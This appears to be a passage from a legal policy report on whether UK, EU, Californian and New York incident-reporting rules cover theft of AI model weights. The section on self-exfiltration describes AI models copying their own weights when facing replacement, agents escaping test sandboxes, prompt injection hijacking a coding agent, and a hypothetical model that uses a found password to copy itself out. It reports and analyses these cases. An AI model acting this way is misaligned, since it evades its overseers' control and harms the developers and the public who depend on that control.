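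The Google case shows how narrow the first condition is. Google sells cloud computing in the UK, so it is probably a relevant digital service provider already, and Ding used a Google Cloud account to take the documents out. But the cloud service worked as intended when it stored the files he uploaded, and documents that describe a data centre are not part of the systems that run it. Unless Ding had copied them from a system that supported the cloud service, the theft would not meet the first condition. An intrusion like the one at OpenAI would also not meet it unless the messages revealed a way into the live service.

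Ministers could close this gap without another Act. Part 3 of the Bill lets them make regulations about systems "used or relied on in connection with" essential activities, a phrase broader than the wording of the reporting tests. They could use this power to require reports of serious thefts from a regulated developer's research or office systems, if those systems were sufficiently connected with its regulated service.

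### Employees with valid access

An employee may be able to steal files without breaking into anything. Suppose an engineer at the regulated developer has permission to open the live model's weights, copies them to a personal account and leaves for a competitor. The service relies on the storage system that held the weights, so meeting the first condition depends on whether the engineer has affected that system's security.

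The developer could argue that the engineer's theft did not compromise the system's security, because the company had given the engineer access and the system is as good at keeping strangers out as it was before. On this view, the company trusted the wrong person, which is a failure of management and not of the system.

But the definition of security in the 2018 Regulations refers to "any action" and does not say it must come from an outsider. Permission to open a file for work is also different from permission to take it home. Once the engineer moved the weights to a personal account, the company lost control over who could read them, as it would after a hack.

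The criminal law on hacking treats employees similarly, though in different words. In 1999 the House of Lords considered the case of a credit company employee who had looked up customer accounts outside her assigned work. It held that permission to use some data on a computer does not make access to other data lawful. The decision shows that a valid login does not prove that access was proper, but it would not directly cover the engineer, who had permission to open the files that were stolen.

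The better view is that such copying does affect security, but how the employee did it matters. Ding's method is the clearest case because he defeated a safeguard by removing information that Google's security systems could have used to recognise the documents. The case is harder if an engineer uploads the weights in the ordinary way and the system has no safeguard against it. The developer might argue that no safeguard failed, but it would then have to explain to its regulator why it had none.

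An engineer who memorises a training method and describes it to a new employer has probably not caused an incident. The company has lost a secret, but nothing has happened to its systems beyond an employee reading a document at work. This matters more for algorithmic secrets than for weights, which are too large to memorise.

### Copying a model by querying it

A competitor can copy many of a model's abilities without taking any files. The competitor opens accounts with the developer, sends the model a very large number of questions and records the answers. It then trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers call this distillation, and many use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission.

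The result is a different model with some of the same abilities. The competitor never sees the original weights, and its copy may be weaker on subjects the questions did not cover. The competitor also has to pay for its own training, although it may save much of the cost of working out what good answers look like.

This would probably not be an incident under the Bill, because the developer's system is meant to supply answers to account holders. The weights and other customers' conversations stay confidential. The developer has lost a commercial advantage, and its usual remedies are to close the accounts and sue for breach of its terms of use.

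The case for an incident is slightly stronger if a competitor uses thousands of fake accounts to get round the developer's ban on customers from its country, because it has defeated a safeguard. But that safeguard controls who may buy the service, and a permitted customer could have obtained the same answers. If the competitor's questions slowed the service for everyone else, that would be an incident whatever the competitor's purpose, because it affected the operation of the system.

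Queries can sometimes reveal part of a model's weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models by sending chosen queries and analysing the numerical results. Such an attack compromises the confidentiality of stored data, so it could meet the first condition for reporting. However, one layer is not enough to run a model, and its loss would be unlikely to have a significant impact in the UK.

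### Other UK duties to disclose a theft

A theft that the Bill does not cover might still come to light through another legal duty, most likely the one to report personal data breaches. An organisation must tell the Information Commission within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

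Stolen staff messages would often meet this test, because employees discuss their health, pay and colleagues in them. A British company that suffered an intrusion like OpenAI's would not be exempt merely because the hacker took no customer data, since employees have the same protection. Training code usually contains little personal data beyond its programmers' names. Weights might meet the test if the model could reproduce facts about real people from its training data, but the developer could often argue that the risk to any one person was small.

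Through this duty, a regulator would therefore learn of some intrusions, but not necessarily what made them serious. The report must describe the kinds of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the organisation's response. It need not mention that the messages also explained how to train a leading model. The Information Commission could ask further questions because it would also regulate the developer as a digital service provider, but it would first have to suspect that more than personal data had been taken.

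The UK's market abuse rules separately require companies with shares traded on a UK market to publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, unpublished information that would be likely to have a significant effect on the share price. The theft of a model's weights could well qualify if the model accounted for the whole value of a small listed company, but the loss of 2,000 pages probably would not qualify for a company the size of Google. A company may delay publication to protect its legitimate interests, as long as the delay would not mislead the public and the information stays confidential. OpenAI was a private company in 2023, so a rule of this kind would not have applied to it.

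The National Security Act 2023 deals most directly with the thief. Section 2 makes it an offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain, copy or disclose a trade secret without authority if the conduct has the required link to a foreign power. A trade secret must have commercial value that would fall if it became generally known, and its owner could reasonably be expected to protect it. Unpublished weights and training methods meet this definition.

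The Act does not require the victim to report the theft, and English law has no general duty to report a crime. The Act's registration scheme for foreign influence places duties on people who act for foreign powers, not on their victims. The police may therefore never learn of an offence that only the victim has noticed.

The offence might not have covered Ding either. A prosecutor must show either that the thief acted for a foreign power and knew, or ought to have known, that they were doing so, or that they intended to benefit one. Ding's espionage convictions failed on a similar point, because he seems to have been trying to build his own business. An employee who steals in the hope of getting rich can help a foreign country's AI industry as much as a spy can, but is much harder to prosecute under this Act.

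Part 4 of the Bill would let ministers give directions to regulated persons when threats to their systems endanger national security, and gather information from them. A minister who already suspected a theft might use these powers to find out more. They would not help with a theft the government knew nothing about, or with a developer outside the regime.

### Voluntary reports to the NCSC

Any organisation can tell the NCSC about an attack, whether or not the law requires it to. When MPs asked about companies outside the regime in February 2026, the minister, Narayan, said he expected the NCSC to be "deeply engaged" in a sufficiently severe incident, according to TheyWorkForYou. If a leading model's weights or training methods were stolen, that engagement would depend on the victim asking for help or the intelligence agencies discovering the theft themselves.

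A victim has good reasons to ask the NCSC for help. The NCSC may recognise the attackers' methods from other cases, which would be a better basis for identifying them than the guess OpenAI's executives had to make. The NCSC is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone. Under a 2023 agreement with the Information Commissioner's Office, it also seeks a victim's consent before passing on anything the victim has told it in confidence.

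In the same debate, the Conservative MP Bradley Thomas said that Marks & Spencer representatives had at times found it much easier to get information from the FBI than from British authorities after the attack on the retailer. A developer with American investors and customers might reasonably call the FBI first.

A developer may also prefer a voluntary report to a compulsory one because a compulsory report could lead to public disclosure. Under new regulation 12B in the Bill as introduced, the Information Commission or the NCSC could tell the public about an incident that a digital service provider had reported, if this was in the public interest and they had consulted the provider. They would have to leave out anything that might harm the provider's security interests, but the Bill protects the provider's commercial interests only when the authorities share information with other regulated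 companies or with foreign governments.

A developer that feared for its reputation would have a reason to read "relied on to provide" as narrowly as possible. It could then tell the NCSC in confidence, or tell only its own staff, as OpenAI did.

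## A model that copies itself out, and the 2026 clause on AI agents

An AI model's weights could also leave its developer's computers without a human thief. Developers increasingly run models as agents, using software that lets the model open files, run commands and use the internet. The software feeds the results back to the model so that it can choose its next step. An agent that can reach the files holding its own weights could copy them to a server outside the company, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

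In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI agents to the Bill. It lets ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State functions where a compromise of a relevant system may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. This wording suggests events such as a model copying itself out, but the clause may not cover every such case. It gives the government a role after the event but does not itself require anyone to report it.

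### Whether a model could do this

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published experiments in December 2024 in which it gave models a goal and left files for them to find. These included a note that the developer was about to replace them with a model that had a different goal. In some runs, a model copied files that appeared to be its own weights to another server, though the files were dummies and the server was part of the test.

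In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining money and computers, getting the weights out, running them elsewhere and staying in operation. The best models at the time could take weights from lightly protected systems but struggled to keep a copy running. Models have improved greatly since then.

AI agents have also left test environments. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an American debate about who is liable when agents escape the sealed environments meant to contain them and hack other systems. By December, House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies over such hacks (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). Hacking an outside computer is different from copying weights to it, but a model that can hack the computer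 has some of the skills it needs to copy weights there.

Copying the 2 terabytes in the example theft would take 160 seconds at the full speed of one 100-gigabit link. Running the copy is harder, because the weights alone would need at least eleven AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A model that copied itself to an ordinary rented server would therefore be stored there but not running, though anyone who found the files could move them to better machines.

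### From the October statement to the clause

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, told MPs that the government was considering how the Bill's regime could deal better with AI cyber risks and loss of control. Narayan mentioned finding ways for near misses to be "identified and reported", reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and understanding AI incidents well enough to prevent repeats. A Cabinet Office press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), described loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight.

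The government tabled the clause a week later, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. Telecompaper described its purpose as helping the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. That matches Narayan's point about understanding incidents but not the point about reporting near misses, which ministers would have to pursue in the regulations or elsewhere in the regime.

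The clause gives the Secretary of State functions, which in legislation can be powers or duties. The rest of the regime relies mainly on twelve regulators. Giving the functions to one minister makes some sense for AI agents, since one agent could move from a hospital's network to a power company's within hours. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

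The clause has no practical effect until ministers make the regulations, which will largely determine which companies must cooperate and what they must hand over. Smith expects extensive powers, under which the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms, make developers test their own models and penalise those that refused. The burden would then fall heavily on the company that built the agent, even if the agent had compromised somebody else's system.

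### A person copies the weights

The clause does not cover the example theft as described, because the group broke in and copied the files itself and nobody lost control of an AI agent.

An investigator may not know at the start whether an agent or a thief copied the weights, however, and the clause applies where a compromise "may" be due to loss of control. Suppose the developer's engineers use a coding agent with its own account on the company's network, and the records show that this account copied the weights. Either the agent did it unprompted or someone stole the account's password. Until the developer can rule out the agent, the Secretary of State could have grounds to use the new functions, and might end up investigating an ordinary theft.

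Speculation that an agent was involved should not be enough. Almost any unexplained intrusion at an AI company could in theory be the work of an agent, and if the power covered all of them, the words about loss of control would add little. The regulations could require some evidence of an agent's involvement.

### A thief uses an agent

Attackers already use AI agents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers presented the task to the model as legitimate security testing, and it carried out most of the work. If a group stole weights this way, how the clause applied would depend on who, if anyone, had lost control of the agent.

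| How the agent is involved | Who has lost control of it | Does the wording fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The thief's own agent follows the thief's instructions | Nobody | Probably not |
| The thief tricks another company's agent into helping | Arguably the company that supplies the agent | Doubtful |
| The thief takes over an agent that the victim uses | The victim | Probably |
| The thief's agent copies weights that the thief never asked for | The thief | Yes, if read literally |

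The case for covering a tricked agent is that its supplier never meant it to attack anyone and did not notice when it did. The clause refers to "oversight" as well as "control", and a supplier that does not know what its agent is doing has arguably lost oversight of it.

But the government's own language suggests that misuse of an agent is not in itself loss of control. Narayan described agents that "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions", whereas an agent that breaks into a network for its user is doing what that user asked. Narayan also mentioned AI cyber risk and loss-of-control risk separately, as the Cabinet Office did with failures and malicious use. There would be little reason to separate them if every misuse of an agent counted as loss of control. A court would give a press release little weight, but the distinction also matches ordinary speech.

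The clause fits better when the thief takes over the victim's agent. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its owner. If a developer's coding agent followed such instructions and uploaded the weights, the developer would have lost control of its own software, even though a human thief was involved.

The last case in the table is harder to apply because it depends on whether the agent exceeded the thief's instructions, which the victim and the government are unlikely to know.

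### A model under test copies itself

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model on its research network. The testers ask the model to fix some faulty software. While doing so, it finds a password, uses it to open the storage that holds its own weights, and copies them to a server outside the company. Nobody told it to do this, and the testers notice the next morning.

This is a loss of control on any sensible reading. It would not be one if the testers had asked the model to try to escape and it had copied dummy files within a sealed environment, because the model would have done what they wanted. But if it then reached a real server that they had not meant it to reach, they would have lost control even though they had asked for an attempt.

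It is less clear that the model has compromised a relevant system. The Bill is mainly about the systems behind essential and digital services, and the Cabinet Office presented the planned changes as protection for services such as hospitals and utilities. If "relevant system" has a similar meaning in the regulations, the result depends on which computers the model affected:

- **The developer's research network.** This would probably fall outside the clause if the developer is unregulated, or if its regulated service does not rely on that network.
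- **A cloud provider's storage.** This supports a regulated service, so the clause could apply if the model broke through the provider's security. As with a human thief, the case is weaker if the model used the developer's own valid password.
- **The outside server.** The clause could apply if the model broke into a server that a hospital relies on. It probably would not apply if the model opened an account with a small hosting company and paid for the space.

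The clause may therefore apply even if the victim is not a regulated person, but somebody's relevant system must be involved. On this reading, the government could investigate a model that hid a copy of itself on a hospital's server but not one that moved from an unregulated laboratory to a rented machine, which may be just as dangerous. A wider definition that included developers' research systems would remove this gap, but it would also strengthen Smith's criticism.

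The question behind the August amendment published by UK Parliament is whether AI services already count as digital services. This matters here too, because a developer whose service is regulated is more likely to have systems that qualify.

Blocked attempts are also hard to classify. If a firewall stops the upload, the weights have not left, and the developer could say that the model compromised nothing. The government could answer that the model had already compromised the storage system by using a password without permission. If the model only searched for a password and found none, there would be little basis for calling that a compromise. Yet a failed attempt by a model to copy itself out is an obvious example of the near misses in Narayan's statement, and other developers would have good reason to want to know about it.

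### A power to investigate and a duty to report

A minister can investigate only after learning that there may be something to investigate. In the example of the unreleased model, perhaps a dozen employees would know what had happened. If they kept it within the company, as OpenAI's executives did with the 2023 theft, the Secretary of State's new functions would make no difference.

The existing reporting tests could fill part of this gap, because they do not depend on who or what caused an incident. A model copying its own weights falls within "any action" in the definition of security. Once the weights are on a server the developer does not control, they are no longer confidential, even if nobody has read them. A regulated developer would therefore have to apply the same two conditions as after a human theft.

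A significant impact may be easier to show when a model copies itself out than when a person steals it, because the developer has direct evidence that the model will break rules without being asked, rather than having to guess what a thief wants. If customers are already using the same model, it may also break rules on their systems. But if the model is unreleased and sits on a separate research network, the condition on systems would usually rule out a duty to report, as it does after a human theft.

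Ministers might try to use the clause to create a reporting duty, for example by giving the Secretary of State the function of receiving notifications. The legal basis for that duty would be weak if the clause only gives functions to the Secretary of State, because courts are reluctant to read general words as creating new duties backed by penalties. The wider power in Part 3 would be safer, although ministers would first have to bring AI development within it.

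### The objections to the clause

Smith complained that the clause came too late for proper scrutiny, and the dates support her. According to the stages listed by UK Parliament, the government tabled it four months after MPs had passed the Bill and more than six weeks after the Lords committee's sitting of 3 September. The clause leaves most of its content to regulations, so it falls within the remit of the Lords committee that checks whether bills give ministers too much power, but that committee had already published its report on 21 July.

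Smith expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to scrutinise the clause. MPs could also scrutinise it on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, but by then they could not send it to a committee to hear evidence from developers. They rejected one amendment, but it was almost certainly not the AI clause, because the government had proposed that clause and had lost votes in the Lords on other subjects. The clause was very likely to become law.

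Her other objection is that the government could regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith argued that Britain already waits longer for some foreign models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. It found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the European Union. Those delays came before the clause, so they are not evidence of its effect, but an American company might hesitate to launch a product in Britain if doing so exposed its laboratories to inspection.

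The government says the clause is narrow. This is a fair description of when it applies, since there must be a compromise and a possible loss of control of an agent. Smith's account of free-ranging inspections leaves out those conditions. But the description is less convincing once the conditions are met, because the regulations will decide how far an inspection can go, and a single suspicious event might lead to demands for a developer's internal tests.

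The power can hardly be useful unless it also covers foreign companies. Most leading models come from abroad, so a clause limited to British developers would miss most of the agents at work in British hospitals and power companies. But if an American model under test in California copied itself to another server in California, no British system would be involved and the clause should not apply.

A copy might also end up abroad. Telecompaper reported that the government planned, alongside the clause, to restrict international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK's Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If a model copied itself from a British data centre to a server in Singapore, British authorities might need another legal route to tell Singapore what was on the server.

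## Laws abroad that name the theft

The European Union, California and New York have reporting rules that expressly mention trade secrets or model weights, while the reporting tests in the 2018 Regulations and the Bill mention neither. Under an EU network security regulation, the loss of a trade secret is enough to require a report, and an EU code of practice for AI developers names the exfiltration of weights. California and New York also name it, but they require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the example theft would not have to be reported there.

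### The EU rule on trade secrets

The EU has replaced the directive behind the 2018 Regulations with a stricter one, adopted in 2022 and known as NIS2. Organisations covered by NIS2 must report "significant" incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out what counts as significant for eleven kinds of firm:

- providers of cloud computing, data centres and content delivery networks (which keep copies of web content close to the people who view it)
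- managed service providers and managed security service providers
- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks
- two kinds of firm that run the internet's address system: DNS service providers and the registries for top-level domains such as .eu
- trust service providers, which support things like electronic signatures

The regulation is in force, according to the EU's legal database. It does not list AI developers, so a developer has duties under it only if it also runs one of the listed services.

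Under Article 3(1)(b), an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing the exfiltration of trade secrets" of the firm. This applies whatever the secrets are worth, however many users are affected, and even if the service kept running. EU law defines a trade secret in much the same way as the UK's National Security Act 2023, so unpublished weights and training methods qualify.

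Suppose a cloud company has trained its own model and the group copies the weights. In the EU, the company would have to report the theft regardless of what the model can do or what the thief wants. NIS2 requires the company to send the national authority or cyber response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Under the Bill, the same company would first have to decide whether the theft was likely to have a significant impact in the UK.

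The phrase "capable of causing" extends the rule to an intruder who reaches the folder holding the weights but loses access before copying anything. It doesn't cover every phishing email, because NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services and uses a separate term, "near miss", for events that were successfully prevented.

The trade secret rule also covers office systems, which the Bill's tests mostly do not. Linwei Ding copied documents about supercomputers while he was a Google employee. A theft like his would be an exfiltration of trade secrets even though the cloud service kept working normally. The thief can be an insider, since the regulation's introductory recitals mention insider threats and employees who misuse their access.

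A company would probably have to report stolen research even if the theft did not affect its services. It could object that NIS2 itself requires reports only of incidents with a significant impact on "the provision of their services". But under the regulation, an incident is significant if it meets any one of the listed criteria. The criterion on trade secrets would add very little if services also had to suffer, because other criteria already cover interruptions.

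A stronger objection is that the secrets must belong to "the relevant entity", the firm that provides the regulated service. A technology group may run its social network through an Irish company and keep its AI research in an American parent. If thieves copied the parent's weights, the Irish company could say that it had lost none of its own secrets.

### A customer's weights under the EU regulation

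The wording of Article 3(1)(b) does not clearly cover weights held in rented storage, because the cloud provider is the regulated firm but the trade secret belongs to the AI developer that rents the storage.

Article 7 largely fills this gap. For cloud providers, an incident is also significant if a "suspectedly malicious action" compromises the confidentiality of data related to the provision of the service, however few users are affected. A compromise with no suspected malicious cause must affect more than 5 per cent of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. A provider would therefore have to report the theft of one developer's weights by a spy, but would not usually have to report a configuration error that exposed the same files.

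A cloud storage provider could not convincingly argue that a customer's files are not "related to the provision" of its service, since keeping those files is the service. The government's August amendments added a similar phrase to the Bill's list of factors. In the EU, however, a malicious loss of such data is enough to make an incident reportable, while under the Bill it is one factor among several.

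The same rule on malicious action applies to managed service providers and data centres. It has less effect on data centres, because an operator that supplies only space and electricity can say that its tenants' files have nothing to do with that service. But if someone stole a drive, the operator would have to report the thief's entry without finding out what was on the drive or whether it was encrypted, because under Article 8 any incident that compromises physical access to a data centre is significant.

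Direct financial loss can also make the theft reportable. The threshold is €500,000 or 5 per cent of the firm's annual turnover, whichever is lower, so the percentage applies to firms with a turnover below €10 million. The loss must be the regulated firm's own. It can include lost revenue, compensation to customers and the cost of forensic investigators. After a three-week intrusion, the investigators alone might cost enough to meet the threshold. The firm could not simply count what it spent on training, because it still has the weights.

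### The EU code of practice for AI developers

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), drafted by independent experts, describes how developers can meet these duties.

Measure 9.3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires a developer that has signed the code to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. The report goes to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where applicable. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody was injured and no service stopped. A signatory that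 discovered the example theft would therefore have to report it.

The brackets around "self-" mean that the measure covers both theft by a person and a model that copies itself out. The measure's opening words fit human theft badly, because they refer to incidents that the involvement of the developer's model "led to", and stolen weights are the object of a theft, not its cause. But a developer that relied on those words to exclude human theft would have to explain why the code mentions ordinary exfiltration at all.

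The initial report must cover, as far as the developer knows, the dates of the incident, the resulting harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The AI Office would therefore learn which model was stolen, which a British report about stolen personal data might omit. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code does not define when a theft of weights is resolved. The more sensible reading is that it is resolved once the intruders are out and the investigation is over, because requiring the developer to recover the copy could make the updates continue indefinitely.

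Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable, and they must update the report if that explanation no longer holds. A theft may require an update, because an explanation that relied on refusals built into the model, or on closing the accounts of users who misuse it, would look much weaker once a foreign state had its own copy of the model.

The code gives algorithmic secrets less protection because it does not name them in this measure, and a hack that only exposes engineers' messages does not involve a model. A developer could reasonably conclude that it need not report a theft like the one from OpenAI's messaging system.

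### How binding the code is

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, companies that sign need less paperwork to show compliance and have more legal certainty. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they have signed the code. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the five-day deadline and the reference to weights appear only in the code.

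Whether a theft of weights is a "serious incident" under the Act therefore matters. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A developer that had not signed could argue that copying a file does not harm property, as a cloud provider might under the ICO's threshold for material damage.

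Even a signatory could try this argument, because the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. But the code lists cybersecurity breaches as a separate category with their own deadline, which would be pointless if a breach also had to cause one of the harms in the Act. Signatories have accepted that list. One that broke the code would lose the easiest way to show that it complied with the Act, but the AI Office could fine it only for violating the Act itself.

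### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes later training, such as fine-tuning. A model below the threshold is outside the duty, however capable it is. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition.

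Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. This includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The example theft killed or injured nobody, so the developer does not have to report it.

The law also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this does not cover weight thefts that are dangerous and have not yet hurt anyone. The deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights counts as one only if somebody has already come to harm.

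If the thieves use their copy to attack a hospital a year later and a patient dies, the theft has arguably resulted in a death, and the developer has 15 days from discovering that to report it. But the developer may never learn of the connection, because the copy runs on the thieves' computers and the developer has no record of how they used it.

The definition also covers more unusual cases, including harm that has already happened from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model carrying out a cyber attack with no meaningful human oversight and contributing to more than a billion dollars of damage. The law counts intangible property, but a developer could not count the value of its own lost secret towards that figure, because the damage must come from something the model did.

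Another part requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have to report a model that copied out its own weights and falsified the logs, but this part would not cover a spy who took the same files. It might not cover the model either if the model did not try to hide what it was doing.

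The injury condition was a late change. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the July 2025 draft required reports of thefts or unauthorised changes that could lead to safety risks. An amendment on 5 September limited the requirement to events that caused injury or death. The office of Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, could not say why the bill was amended or who had made individual edits.

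Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told the newspaper that exfiltration should be a "huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure, and injuries come afterwards. The condition gives developers a clear test and saves the state from handling reports of thefts that turn out to be harmless. But a report is most useful to authorities before anyone uses the stolen copy, and the condition means developers don't have to report then.

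SB 53 has some indirect effects on what a developer must do after a theft. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. A developer that promised in its framework to tell the government about any stolen weights would break the law by failing to do so. The law also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that had discovered a theft could not safely assure the public that its weights were secure.

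Employees may be able to report a theft themselves. The law protects staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. For this purpose, the definition of an incident is wider and includes a theft of weights that causes loss of property. The wider definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not change what the company must report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also links to a portal where any member of the public can submit a confidential report.

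### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) originally went further, requiring a report if an incident provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A hostile state's theft of a leading model would have been a natural example.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then repealed the original article and adopted California's definition almost word for word. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). A theft of weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the computing threshold is also 10^26 operations. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the change as closer alignment with California.

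New York's deadline is shorter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The reporting section takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer had this duty in early December 2026.

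Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department may pass reports to other government bodies. Federal intelligence agencies could therefore learn of a theft through New York, but only after someone had died or been injured.

Both states require frontier developers of any size to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face civil penalties for failing to do so. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

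Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Whether federal law overrides the states

No federal statute had replaced these state laws by early December 2026, although Congress had considered it. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported on a House draft in June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also have overridden state AI laws.

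*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of December, none of which would override stronger state laws.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own, though New York would still require a copy of each report. A federal rule without the injury condition could therefore get the example theft reported to the government even if the states never changed their definitions.

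### The four texts beside the Bill

| Law | Who must report | Weights or trade secrets named? | Harm required | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/2690 | Eleven kinds of digital firm | Trade secrets | None beyond actual or possible exfiltration | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National authority or cyber response team |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Weights | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
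| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Weights | Death or bodily injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Weights | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The Bill | Operators of essential services, and digital and managed service providers | Neither | Significant impact in the UK, actual or likely; for data centres, also one that could have happened | 24 hours, then 72 hours | The organisation's regulator, with a copy to the NCSC |

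The harm column for SB 53 and the RAISE Act applies to theft of weights by a person. California and New York can both require a report about a deceptive model even if no one is injured.

### What each design misses

The EU regulation is a network security law. It works well for a technology company that both runs a listed service and trains models, because it protects weights, training code and design documents equally. The company does not have to judge whether the model is dangerous. The regulation's main weakness is that it may not cover a company that only develops AI, even one with the most capable model in the world.

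The regulation also requires firms to report the loss of any stolen trade secret on the same terms, whether it is a leading AI model or a price list, which can be a trade secret. Regulators may receive many reports about ordinary commercial secrets, and the few that matter to national security may not stand out. The authority that receives these reports specialises in networks and may have nobody who can judge what a stolen model could do.

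The AI laws, by contrast, apply directly to the developer, which knows most about the model. Under the EU code, the report also goes to an office that already has the developer's own account of the model's risks. But none of the three mentions algorithmic secrets. If a foreign state stole the secrets of training a leading model, it could build several of its own, and the developer would usually not have to report the theft under these laws.

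The two American laws also place no duty on other companies, so neither would require a cloud provider to tell anyone if it noticed that somebody had copied a developer's weights. The regulation, by contrast, requires the provider to report a malicious loss of data from its own service. The thresholds for computing power also exclude smaller models, including specialised ones that might be very useful to an attacker.

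The EU's two sets of rules partly cover each other's gaps. A company that runs a cloud service and has signed the code would report stolen weights to a national authority within 24 hours and to the AI Office within five days. But neither set of rules covers the theft of training methods from a company that only develops AI.

### Whether a firm in London would be reporting abroad anyway

AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the code's framework applies to developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A London developer that had signed the code and sold a leading model in France would therefore have to tell the AI Office about the example theft, even if the thieves broke into servers in London and the developer did not have to report it to any British regulator.

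Google DeepMind is the obvious example. Its parent group sells Gemini models throughout the EU and Google has signed the code, so if Gemini's weights were stolen from London, Google should report the theft to the AI Office within five days of discovering it. The code does not require the AI Office to tell the UK.

The position is less clear for an unreleased model. The code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests a developer preparing a model for the EU market should report its theft. If the developer never meant to sell the model there, it could argue the AI Act did not apply.

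A London cloud provider with customers in the EU would also have duties under NIS2, which requires providers outside the EU that offer services there to appoint a representative in a member state. That state's authorities then supervise the provider. The trade secret criterion is not limited to effects in the EU, although several of the criteria on interrupted services count only users there. A provider with a representative in Ireland might therefore have to report the theft of its own model to the Irish authorities, even if it had kept the weights in London and no EU customer was affected.

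A London data centre would usually have nothing to report under NIS2. It supplies space in the UK, and having a French tenant does not obviously mean it offers a service in France.

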